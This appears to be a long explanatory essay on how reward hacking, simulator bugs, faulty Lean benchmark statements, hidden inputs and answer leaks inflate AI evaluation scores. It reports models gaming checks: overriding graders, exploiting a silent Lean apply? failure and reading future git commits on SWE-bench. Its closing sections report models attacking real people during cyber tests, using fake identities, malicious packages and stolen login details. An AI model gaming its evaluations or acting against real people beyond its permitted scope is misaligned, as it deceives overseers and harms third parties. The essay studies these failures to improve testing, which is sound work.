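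Such corrections depend on knowing how large the errors usually are. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) develops confidence intervals for a policy chosen because it did best in a trial, where ordinary intervals are unreliable. The spread of a trial's data indicates how much chance affects the results, but it does not indicate the size of a simulator's error. If the winning policy led only because of lucky random seeds, running it again with new seeds would show this. An error in how the simulator scores the policy would recur in every run, so only a test outside that simulator can reveal it.

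The figure of 2.5 also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, with no extreme cases. A fault like the shelf corner breaks this assumption. If each of 100 policies has a one per cent chance of using a fault worth 50 points, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does, and that policy will almost certainly score highest. Training inflates the score further, because each round starts from the previous round's winners. But 100 slightly different copies of one policy share most of their errors, so choosing among them inflates the score less than choosing among 100 unrelated policies.

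### Better tuning and a broken simulator

If searching harder makes exploits more likely, improving an agent's settings alone should sometimes lead it to a fault it had missed. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) found such a case by accident in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They used PETS, an existing algorithm that learns to predict what its environment will do and plans from those predictions. Experts usually choose its many settings, such as how far ahead to plan, by hand, but the team automated the choice.

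One of the test tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged robot in MuJoCo earns reward for moving forward quickly. Automatic tuning raised the final score to about ten times what PETS achieved with an expert's settings. Some of the tuned agents turned continuous cartwheels instead of running, which let them build up far more speed. In some runs the speed grew until MuJoCo's numbers overflowed and the simulation broke down. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the team's companion article, quotes MuJoCo's warning about a "Nan, Inf or huge value" in the robot's acceleration.

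Two faults, one in the objective and one in the environment, probably contributed to the tenfold gain. The task rewards forward speed, so a robot that could cartwheel faster than it could run would deserve a high score even in a perfect simulator. To that extent the objective is at fault, as it was when Karl Sims's creatures fell over to gain speed. But no physical robot could accelerate without limit, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the runaway speed to a bug in the environment. The published scores don't show how much each fault contributed.

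The tuning results also suggest that a stronger search does not always find more errors. One method trained a population of agents, regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varied the copied settings. In one set of runs, its top five agents averaged about 50,000 points. A variant of this method returned agents to an earlier saved version when their performance dropped. When Zhang and colleagues used this variant to tune the planner's settings, most of its agents finished at around 10,000 points with a fast, ordinary run. An agent has to stumble and fall before it can learn to roll, so the variant's safeguard against bad training runs, though sensible, hid the fault by repeatedly replacing agents that stumbled with better runners.

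Luck also played a part. The best-scoring schedules of changing settings did not work reliably when the team reused them in new runs of the same task. A developer who had trained a few agents and only seen them run would have had little reason to suspect the simulator.

*Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an Interconnects essay by a co-author of the study, argues that the gap between simulation and reality prevents some of the most exploitative behaviour in robots, because physical motion gives feedback far more slowly than a computer does. A software agent gets feedback quickly and may be trained in the same environment where it will be used, so the essay predicts exploits there. This seems right about the harm an exploit can do after training. But an exploit makes a robot's simulated score misleading, whereas a software agent may earn the same score in the real program if the exploit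 still works there.

### More capable agents and worse results

A year later, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied a related problem more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They deliberately gave agents flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood-sugar control and the Atari game *Riverraid*. For each of nine flawed rewards, they defined a true reward that expressed what a designer would want. They then trained neural networks of very different sizes and, in some settings, varied the length of training or the precision of the agent's actions.

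In one traffic task, the agent was meant to keep commutes short, but its reward was average speed. Small networks learned to slow the other traffic slightly so that a car could merge onto the motorway, but larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway then kept moving, which raised the average speed, but the stopped car never completed its commute. This change came suddenly at a certain network size, so it would have been hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

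Flawed rewards led to worse true results in five of the nine cases, and four of those five involved such a sudden change. The other four flaws did no harm as the networks grew, but one of them, a *Riverraid* reward that penalised jerky movement too lightly, did harm when the agent trained for longer. Network size and training time are evidently not interchangeable measures of how hard an agent searches.

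Most of this concerns flawed objectives, so it is only indirect evidence about simulator error. But the experiments also revealed a real simulator bug. Pan and colleagues rewarded some *Riverraid* agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some of these agents found a way to halt their plane at the start of the level while the game continued, which earned them a high reward for staying alive.

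They also found that the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in nearly every setting, and reward hacking happened anyway. The correlation was usually lower for fully trained policies than for policies from the first one per cent of training, because the two groups encountered different situations. This finding applies directly to the correlations that roboticists use to judge simulators, since a high correlation measured on early or ordinary policies may not last once an agent has trained long enough to exploit the simulator's errors.

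Recent work with language models provides similar but less conclusive evidence. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks that offered shortcuts, such as altering a checking program or copying answers from a file that the grader had left accessible. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, took shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9 per cent. Because the two models differ in all of their later training, the comparison shows an association and not the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

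*Countdown-Code* (2026) instead followed individual models as they trained in an environment where they could override the program that checked their answers, then tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. For one seven-billion-parameter coding model, the rate of exploit-like solutions rose from 4 per cent before training to 41 per cent afterwards. On HumanEval the models used a different exploit, writing the expected outputs of the visible tests into their code. Practice on one faulty environment had apparently made the model more likely to exploit another. Part of the increase came from an earlier stage of training on example solutions rather than from reinforcement learning.

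### Errors that no agent exploits

Many simulator errors never affect a score, even when agents could exploit them. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in the code of five text-based games and left the faulty code where language models could read it. The 12 models exploited the bugs in an average of 34.8 per cent of trials, with each series of three games counted as one trial. Rates ranged from 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 50 per cent for Qwen3.6-Plus. In the other trials, about two-thirds of the total, the model either missed the bug or chose not to use it.

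Those models had not trained on the faulty games, so any search took place within a single trial. In a related experiment, three models played ten games of *Wordle* in a row. The solution was hidden in a file, and the models kept their memory from game to game. They often needed several games to find the file, but a model that had used it once nearly always used it again. Repeated training on the same game would probably have a similar but more lasting effect.

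Some errors are too hard to reach. Suppose a fault appears only after 20 exact consecutive moves, with five possible actions at each move. Random play would produce that sequence about once in 95 trillion attempts, so an agent that trains for a billion games will almost certainly miss it. But if each correct move earned a point, the agent could find the sequence one move at a time, perhaps within a hundred attempts. How hard an error is to find therefore depends on the rewards along the way as well as on how rare it is. The same applies to other kinds of search, including programs that look for proofs and might find a false one that a faulty checker accepts.

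Other errors are easy to reach but don't raise the score. A bug that gives the player the wrong colour leaves the score unchanged. If a bug takes points away, training teaches the agent to avoid it, as the coin collector does when it stops at 255. The agent then behaves differently than it would in a correct game, even though it isn't exploiting the bug.

How much an agent gains from an exploit also depends on how well it can do without it. Roth and colleagues made three games harder by allowing fewer guesses in *Wordle*, adding disks to the *Tower of Hanoi* and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Most models cheated more often as the difficulty rose. Thaman likewise found that models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks used them more often on harder versions. Designers who make an environment's tasks harder may need to check it again, even if it seemed safe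 on easy tasks.

Nobody knows what share of simulator errors agents eventually exploit. Lehman and colleagues have a category of anecdotes, "unintended debugging", in which evolution exposed faults that programmers had not noticed. But they selected their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, which leaves out uneventful experiments. They also point out that researchers tend to fix the bug, adjust the experiment and report only the final result, so many exploits are missing from the published record.

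An error that has never affected an agent may still affect a better agent later, as the faulty score counter in *Montezuma's Revenge* did.

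## Can a proof checker accept something that has not been proved?

Many AI systems that prove theorems are trained and tested in Lean, a programming language in which people write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. Lean is a closed digital system whose rules are the rules of logic, and one wrong step makes a whole proof fail. Even so, in 2025 an AI model got credit for theorems it had not proved, and other models have correctly proved different theorems from the ones their examiners intended.

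### What the kernel checks

A Lean user starts with a formal statement, such as that for any two claims A and B, if "A and B" is true then "B and A" is true. The proof is a program that takes a pair, consisting of a proof of A and a proof of B, and swaps them. Lean's kernel, a small program at the centre of the system, checks that the output is the kind of object the statement requires. The kernel would reject a proof that returned the pair in its original order.

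Writing such programs by hand is slow, so people use tactics, commands that build parts of a proof automatically. A bug in a tactic does not make Lean unreliable, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic builds. Once the kernel accepts a theorem, Lean adds it to a record of theorems that later proofs can use.

A user who is not ready to prove a step can write `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean then prints a warning and records that the theorem depends on an extra axiom, `sorryAx`. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and a finished proof normally depends on at most three standard ones.

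*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how a typical test of an AI prover works. Someone translates a problem from English into a formal statement, a model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and the test harness counts the successes. Lean's kernel guarantees only that a proof it accepts establishes the formal statement. It cannot check whether that statement matches the English problem, or whether the harness counts only proofs that the kernel has accepted.

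### Thirteen extra problems

In April 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a pair of models trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. One has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and the other has seven billion. DeepSeek tested both on PutnamBench, a set of Lean translations of problems from a difficult North American undergraduate mathematics competition. It left out nine of the 658 problems because they did not work with its version of Lean. With 1,024 attempts at each of the rest, the larger model solved 49, far more than any earlier system.

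The smaller model solved 23 problems when it wrote proofs without reasoning first, including 13 that the larger model had not solved. DeepSeek presented this as a skill that the model had discovered through reinforcement learning. Unlike the larger model's proofs, the smaller model's often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into an ordinary number. In hindsight, the scores were odd, because the smaller model solved only 11 problems when it reasoned first, although reasoning helped it on most other tests.

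Jiang (2025) started a discussion titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2* on the Lean community's public chat on the day of the model's release. The next day another member, Wang Jingting, pointed out that both of the small model's proofs printed in DeepSeek's paper relied on a tactic called `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing.

One of them was for a 2005 problem about an *n* × *n* grid of 1s and −1s. Any two rows are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. The task is to prove that if some *a* rows and *b* columns meet only in 1s, then *ab* ≤ *n*. The model's proof rewrote *ab* and *n* as sizes of sets, used `apply?` to claim that the first was no larger than the second, which was the entire problem, and turned both back into ordinary numbers. The proof never used the fact that the rows are orthogonal, and the claim is false without it. For example,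 choosing every row and column of a 2 × 2 grid of 1s makes *ab* equal to 4, while *n* is 2.

### How the failure stayed hidden

`apply?` searches Lean's library for a theorem that would complete the current step. If it finds none, it prints partial suggestions and fills the gap with a placeholder so that a human user can carry on with the proof. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, this was a placeholder that Lean normally inserts after reporting an error. Lean hides later messages caused by such a placeholder to avoid duplicates. But `apply?` had not reported an error, so the user saw no error or warning.

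The trick also depended on the sizes of the sets. Lean sorts mathematical objects into levels to avoid paradoxes about sets that contain themselves, and nothing in the proof determined which level its sets belonged to. Lean therefore did not add the theorem to its record, but it did not report that failure either, so the file compiled without errors or warnings.

The community took about two days to work this out. Several people first blamed the program that passes code to Lean and collects its messages. Thomas Zhu, who did much of the diagnosis, at first thought the set sizes were a coincidence but later withdrew that. A former member of the DeepSeek team said that the previous model's checker had relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one probably did the same. Such a checker would accept a proof if Lean gave no warning.

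So the kernel had not accepted a false theorem. Patrick Massot, a mathematician who works on Lean, argued in Jiang's thread that DeepSeek's pipeline was mainly at fault because it never checked that the kernel had accepted the proofs. Jason Rute, an AI researcher, replied that nearly all Lean users rely on the same messages. Massot is right about the logic, but Rute's point explains why a competent team could make the mistake.

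The model could learn this without understanding it because, as with other exploits, it only had to happen on the combination during training and be rewarded for it. Rute wondered why a model that could "prove" anything this way did not do so everywhere, and another participant suggested that it had not trained for long enough.

### The corrected counts

Rute (2025) asked DeepSeek to have George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, verify its unpublished proofs. Tsoukalas ran the larger model's 49 proofs through a stricter checker called SafeVerify, and all of them passed. But two of the 49 formal statements contained small mistakes, unrelated to the bug, that made them much easier than the original problems. After Tsoukalas corrected them, the larger model's total was 47 out of 657, which is also the figure in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, the paper on a later prover.

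DeepSeek revised its paper in the summer of 2025 and acknowledged in the new version that the small model had used the bug to pass several Putnam problems. According to *Prover Agent* (2025), which compares another system with DeepSeek's, the results in the revised paper come from a set-up without the bug.

The revised paper also says the behaviour was absent from the larger model's outputs, which may be wrong. DeepSeek had published 439 solutions to miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, and one of them used `apply?` in the same way. A participant in the thread noticed that this solution was missing from the updated collection. They also noticed that the larger model's score in the matching category had dropped from 18 out of 18 to 17, so that model had probably written the solution.

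Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Testers in the thread could reproduce the silent failure only in versions up to 4.12.0, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues date the fix to 4.20.0. Perhaps another change masked the problem before the developers fixed its cause.

Upgrading Lean to close a loophole may lower a model's score on an existing test for reasons unrelated to the quality of its proofs. When one participant ran DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions in Lean 4.19.0, Lean rejected 73 of them, mostly because the library had renamed theorems that the solutions used.

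### An audit of every accepted proof

Fixing Lean does not change a network that has already learned the trick. Vamshi and Yang's *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (August 2026) reported that the small DeepSeek model was still producing such proofs. The paper compared two ways of using the model. In plain sampling, the model writes complete proofs independently of one another. In the paper's tree search, it also proposes and rates intermediate goals, and the search returns most often to goals that earned high ratings and led to proofs that passed the checker.

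They added `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on, to every proof that compiled, then reran Lean. If `sorryAx` appeared in the list, they removed the proof from the count. The table shows the results on 659 Putnam problems.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Removed | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
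| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Quadrupling the number of attempts seemed to give plain sampling five more solutions, but the audit reduced that gain to one. Tree search still solved more problems than plain sampling, though its lead at 32 attempts shrank from 14 problems to seven.

Tree search found more real proofs and more false ones than plain sampling, in roughly similar proportions. The removed proofs made up 31 and 44 per cent of plain sampling's apparent successes and 41 and 43 per cent of tree search's, and each figure comes from a single run. These results do not establish that tree search encourages cheating, although it treated false successes as real ones while it was running. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the higher counts to the search method.

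The two other models in the study produced no such proofs, and neither did the DeepSeek model on miniF2F or two sets of physics problems. Its attempts at one of the 200 problems in one physics set contained the telltale pattern, but none compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model had not learned enough of the physics library to build the surrounding proof.

The initial check was probably partly at fault. The audit used Lean 4.15.0, in which an unfinished `apply?` proof should trigger the usual warning, according to the tests in Jiang's thread. A harness that checked for this warning would presumably have rejected many of these proofs straight away. The counts therefore depend on how weak the initial check was as well as on how often the model used the trick.

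### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect harness would have accepted the proofs for the two Putnam problems with faulty statements, because the model had proved the statements in the benchmark. Checking that a proof establishes its statement is verification, which the kernel can do, but checking that the statement matches the original problem is validation, which it cannot.

Lean's arithmetic is a common source of mismatches. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, so the library supplies values where ordinary mathematics has none. Any number divided by zero is zero. Subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. These conventions are harmless in a carefully written statement, but they can change the meaning of a careless one. Take a familiar identity from school algebra:

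(*a* − *b*)² = *a*² − 2*ab* + *b*²

If the translator declares *a* and *b* to be natural numbers, the identity is false and no prover could prove it, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the left side is 0. On the right side, 4 − 12 gives 0, and adding 9 gives 9. The claim that no number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0 also becomes false, because Lean defines 1/0 as 0. Other claims become too easy. For example, proving that *a* − *b* is not negative takes no work if *a* and *b* are natural numbers.

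Misplaced brackets can do similar damage. The sum of the first *n* odd numbers is *n*², but one version of miniF2F added the even numbers 0, 2, 4 and so on, then added a single 1. For *n* = 3, this gives 7 instead of 9. DeepSeek corrected this statement and two others in its copy of the benchmark.

If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, it can be proved whatever its conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction. CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, includes one about an endless sequence of letters that repeats with a smallest period *N*. An early formal version expressed "smallest" by assuming that the sequence had no period below *N*, but it counted 0 as a possible period. Every sequence is unchanged when shifted by zero places, so the assumption could never be true. According to Jiang's thread, DeepSeek's revised paper describes its model exploiting contradictory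 assumptions in what appears to be the same problem. The kernel correctly accepted that proof, since the conclusion did follow from the assumptions.

Sometimes the original problem is wrong before anyone translates it. ProverBench, DeepSeek's own benchmark, asks for the whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*. With *u* = *y* − 2*x*, it gives them as

*x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ

For *n* = 1 this means *x* = 2 and *u* = 1, so *y* = 5. The left side of the original equation is then 28 and the right side is 40. The correct formula swaps *x* and *u*, which gives *x* = 1 and *y* = 4, and both sides equal 16. The Lean version also did not specify what *u* was.

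Judging whether a difference matters takes mathematical skill. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of a textbook linear algebra exercise from the ProofNet benchmark. The exercise assumes that a vector space is finite-dimensional, and the Lean version omits this assumption. They say the theorem needs it, but the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions if one accepts the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms. The formal statement is more general than the exercise, but still true.

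Misstatements affect research problems as well. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved Problem 124 from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### How common are faulty statements?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote checkers that run inside Lean to search for such faults on a large scale. One looks for divisions and tries to prove that the divisor can't be zero. If it fails, it issues a warning. They ran these checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and got 4,833 findings. Possible division by zero accounted for 1,518 of them and natural-number subtraction for 796.

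Most of these findings are only warnings, because a statement may rule out zero in a way that the checker does not detect. On ProverBench, a language model that read the surrounding code dismissed about a third of them. For 398 findings, Lean could certify a real fault, such as specific numbers that make the statement false.

Neither total is an error rate. Seven of the 13 versions are copies or revisions of miniF2F, so the same mistake can count several times. The checkers also flagged 199 uses of axioms or placeholders, all in ProverBench, which appear to make up about half of the certified faults. A model could cite an axiom in the problem file instead of proving anything, but these faults do not suggest that translators misread the mathematics 199 times.

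miniF2F has several versions, and papers often don't specify which one they used, so a difference between two published scores may be partly due to differences in the problems.

Faulty problem statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on the original and corrected statements of 20 problems with certified faults. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable. After the corrections, DeepSeek's small model solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. If five per cent of a benchmark's problems were impossible and a prover could solve 15 per cent of them once corrected, the faults would lower its score by only 0.75 percentage points. A stronger prover would lose more, since it would solve more of the corrected problems.

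Repairing statements that were too weak had the opposite effect. The provers the team tested had lower pass rates on a hand-corrected version of ProofNet than on the original. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out in an overall score, which makes them harder to notice.

Mistakes in benchmark statements also matter more as provers improve. Joseph Myers, a participant in Jiang's thread, pointed out that some of the Putnam problems DeepSeek's model had failed to solve were probably false as stated. This hardly affects a score of 49 out of 657. But if 10 per cent of a benchmark's statements contain mistakes, it can't reliably compare two provers that both score between 80 and 90 per cent.

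### Checks in layers

No single check would catch all of these failures, so careful examiners combine several.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read Lean's messages | Ordinary errors and unfinished steps | A failure that produces no message |
| Send the recorded theorems through the kernel again | Theorems that entered the record without a proper check | A theorem that never entered the record |
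| List the axioms | Placeholders and added axioms | A bug in the listing command |
| Compare the result with a reference statement | A missing theorem or a changed statement | A mistake in the reference statement |
| Use a separately written kernel | A bug in Lean's own kernel | A mistake in the reference statement |
| Have a mathematician read the statement | A mistranslation | Anything the reader overlooks |

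DeepSeek's case shows why rechecking proofs with the kernel is not enough. The standard tool for this, lean4checker, rechecks only the theorems that a file has added to Lean's record. The false theorems were never added, so the tool reported no errors. SafeVerify, which builds on lean4checker, starts from a list of theorems that the file should contain. When a participant ran it on the miniF2F solutions, it reported that the faulty one was missing.

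Listing the axioms would also have exposed the problem in Lean 4.9.0, because Lean cannot list the axioms of a theorem that does not exist. But while investigating, Zhu found another bug, in version 4.19.0, where the same command reported that an unfinished proof depended on no axioms, although Lean did print an error. A harness that checked for errors and listed the axioms would have caught both bugs, but either check alone would have missed one.

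The axiom list also reveals some shortcuts that look legitimate. The tactic `native_decide`, for example, settles a claim by compiling and running a calculation, so anyone who accepts the result must trust Lean's whole compiler as well as its kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that compiler bugs have allowed people to prove false statements this way. They recommend that tests ban the tactic or restrict it carefully. Comparator, a checker that the Lean community has since released, disallows it.

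A model that can write a whole file, not just a proof, can change what the statement means. One participant in Jiang's thread showed this with a few lines of code that made Lean read the square-root function as one that returns its input unchanged. The next line "proved" that √2 = 2, but the kernel had only accepted that 2 equals 2, which is true. SafeVerify rejected the file because it compares the compiled theorem with a version the examiner compiled separately.

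Strict checking can also reject correct proofs. One miniF2F solution, about numbers below 1,000 with exactly three divisors, used too much memory to finish on participants' laptops, but it passed SafeVerify on a machine with more memory. Someone who recorded only passes and failures would have counted it as another bad proof.

Repeating the check with Lean's own kernel would not reveal a bug in that kernel. For important results, examiners can export the proof and check it with an independently written kernel. An invalid proof would then have to pass both kernels, which is unlikely unless they share a mistake.

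Language models can help with the final layer, comparing the formal statement with the original problem, but they raise many false alarms. In a test on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 detected 91 per cent of the known mismatches, but only 24 per cent of its alarms were correct. This makes it useful for deciding which statements a mathematician should read first.

Even for a famous claim, the part a person has to read can be short. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Lean's mathematical library states it in a single definition: every such point has real part ½, unless it is a negative even number or the number 1. Textbooks do not list 1 as an exception because the zeta function has no value there. Lean has to supply a value, as it does for division by zero, so its definition excludes that point. To trust a Lean proof of the hypothesis, a mathematician would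 need to check this definition and the ones it depends on, such as the definition of the zeta function. The kernels and the axiom list would cover the proof itself, however long it was.

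## What happens when the environment is not sealed off from the outside?

By definition, nothing outside a closed digital system affects it. But a program on an ordinary computer can read the clock, open files, call whichever version of a library is installed, and find data left by an earlier run. Some test environments can also reach the internet. A hidden input is an input that can change a result without appearing in the environment's written rules.

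A test score then depends on three things:

score = *F*(policy, seed, *e*)

Here *e* stands for everything else about the computer and its connections during the run. If the system is closed, changing *e* does not affect the results. If the system is open, a thousand runs on one afternoon may agree closely with each other and still differ from a thousand runs the following week. The coin game could acquire hidden inputs in several ways.

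| Hidden input | Example in the coin game |
|---|---|
| Clock | The program places coins closer together on Sundays |
| File | A settings file on one computer shortens the game to 1,000 moves |
| Software version | A new release of the random-number library puts coins in different places for the same seed |
| Leftover data | The program doesn't clear the old total, so the game after a 60-point game starts at 60 |
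| Network connection | The agent can download a list of coin positions that another player has posted |

### NetHack at full moon

In *NetHack*, the player explores randomly generated dungeons full of monsters and treasure. In May 2024 two machine-learning researchers, Bartłomiej Cupiał and Maciej Wołczyk, reran a neural network that had been scoring about 5,000 points and got only about 3,000. Cupiał recounted on social media that they went back to earlier versions of their code, restored an older set of software libraries and tried a different computer, but the score did not recover. Another researcher then suggested that the cause was probably a full moon, because *NetHack* checks the date on the computer's clock and plays differently when the moon is full.

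This was a serious suggestion, because *NetHack* calculates the phase of the moon from the computer's date. According to NetHackWiki's *Time*, during a full moon the player's luck rises by one point, creatures that switch between human and animal form are usually animals, and attempts to tame a dog at night can fail. The game also displays the message "You are lucky! Full moon tonight." Players had known about this for decades, and *The effects of real-world time, date and moon phase in NetHack* (Waijers and O'Donnell, 2003) describes the same effects in an older version.

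Cupiał and Wołczyk ran the network again with the clock set to a different date, and its score recovered. They had not changed the code, the libraries, the computer or the network, so the date was the cause. None of their earlier tests had changed the date, not even the move to another computer, because both computers' clocks were correct.

Fixing the random seed could not have solved the problem, because a seed determines only the sequence of random numbers. *NetHack* reads the date separately, and the date affects what the game does with those numbers. The same random number might give the player a tame dog on one night and not on another. A fixed seed could have made the low score look more trustworthy, because repeated runs on the same day would have agreed.

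The clock test doesn't show which of the moon's effects lowered the score. An extra point of luck helps the player, so the game probably hadn't become much harder. Cupiał thought the network had not learned to handle the differences, much like the Atari agents whose scores fell when researchers made their games easier.

*NetHack* divides the lunar month into eight phases of three or four days each, so full moon covers about an eighth of the calendar. If the network scores 3,000 at full moon and 5,000 on other days, its average over a month is about 4,750. Nobody could find that average by testing on a single day, however many games they ran. The time of day matters too. Some monsters gain powers between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and the undead do twice as much damage in the hour after midnight. The game uses the machine's local clock, so laboratories in different time zones could start the same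 game with the same seed at the same moment and play under different rules.

*NetHack*'s designers intended the date to affect the game. Testers can give every run the same artificial date to make scores comparable, or try several dates to measure how much the date matters.

### Answers within the agent's reach

Files and network connections can distort a test more than a clock can, because they may give the agent access to the answers. In an account from late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task using information that the test's designers did not intend it to have and would not be available in the situation the test imitates. This can happen even with a problem written after the model's training ended, so keeping test problems out of the training data does not prevent it.

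CAISI used a language model to search the logs of its past tests for cheating, and people checked the successful cases. One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions in which the contestant must find a secret string called a flag. Competitors had posted walkthroughs of many of the challenges online. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge by looking up the answer, and one in which the older o3 did. Agents had also found a solution accidentally left in a configuration file, which they could have read even without internet access.

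SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real bugs in old versions of open-source software. Newer versions already contain the fixes. CAISI allowed internet access so that agents could install the software they needed, but on two of 498 tasks, o3 used that access to read a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. Those two tasks account for 0.4 percentage points of its score. CAISI warns that its search for such cases may have missed some.

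The benchmark also had a leak that agents could exploit without internet access. Programmers record a project's history with a tool called git, which stores each change as a commit. Each task resets the project to the commit just before someone fixed a bug. But some copies still contained the later commits, which an agent could list with an ordinary command. CAISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes looked at future commits, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on.

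A model released in January 2026 gained more from the same leak. IQuest Lab, a Chinese developer, reported that its IQuest-Coder-V1 had solved 81.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a score that would have matched the best commercial models even though this was a fairly small open model. Other developers then noticed that the test copies still contained the future commits and that the model had been looking up fixes. IQuest Lab revised the score to 76.2 per cent, a drop of 26 tasks out of 500.

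The model may have looked up more than 26 answers, because it could have solved some of those tasks unaided. Suppose a model looks up 100 answers but would have solved 75 of the tasks without help. Blocking the lookups would lower its total by 25, while marking all 100 tasks as failures would lower it by 100 and understate the model's ability. Rerunning the test in a clean environment is therefore more informative than subtracting every suspicious success.

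Whether a lookup makes a score misleading also depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to predict how an agent would do in real work, looking up the answer makes it misleading. A working programmer may search the web for advice but can't look up a fix that nobody has written yet, and a hacker attacking a company's network won't find a walkthrough for it. But if the score is only meant to measure whether an agent can obtain a competition flag by any means, finding the flag online is a fair solution.

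### When a test reaches real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could attack cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for such exercises. It deliberately gave the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, seven models made 122 runs, and in ten of these an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

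The investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says some attempts came close to succeeding. The connection was part of the sandbox's design, so no agent had broken out.

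*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the run moved outside the exercise. After its permitted attempts failed, the model noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It searched GitHub for a project that the machine might be downloading and chose one whose developers had no connection with the test. In some runs, the instructions had mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which may have encouraged the model to look elsewhere, but AISI says it behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

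According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), unauthorised actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21 per cent) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. These rates are hard to interpret because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Resetting the test machines between runs would not have removed this data, because it was on somebody else's website.

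In September 2026, Anthropic described four similar but accidental incidents in its own testing. Claude models doing an outside partner's cyber exercises were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

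Finding these leaks afterwards took a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth. It later scanned about 481 million and found no others as serious. A company that believes its test environment is closed has little reason to look for outside contact. The agents' own descriptions could not show whether they had reached the real internet, because they often called it a simulation.

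### Telling the model that its target is real

Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If that mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the most serious run without an internet connection.

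An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary to keep working. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the internet was real. The model continued for up to 50 turns, while a second program made up the websites' responses. In separate copies of the situation, the researchers asked the model directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

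With about four added statements, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be out of bounds and harmful, but it kept attacking. With all 16 statements, it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

With so few runs, the true rates are somewhat uncertain, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The first rate could be anywhere above about 86 per cent, and the second between about 3 and 31 per cent. An explicit prohibition had a large effect but did not always work. Information about the victim had no visible effect on behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute the original attack to a simple factual mistake.

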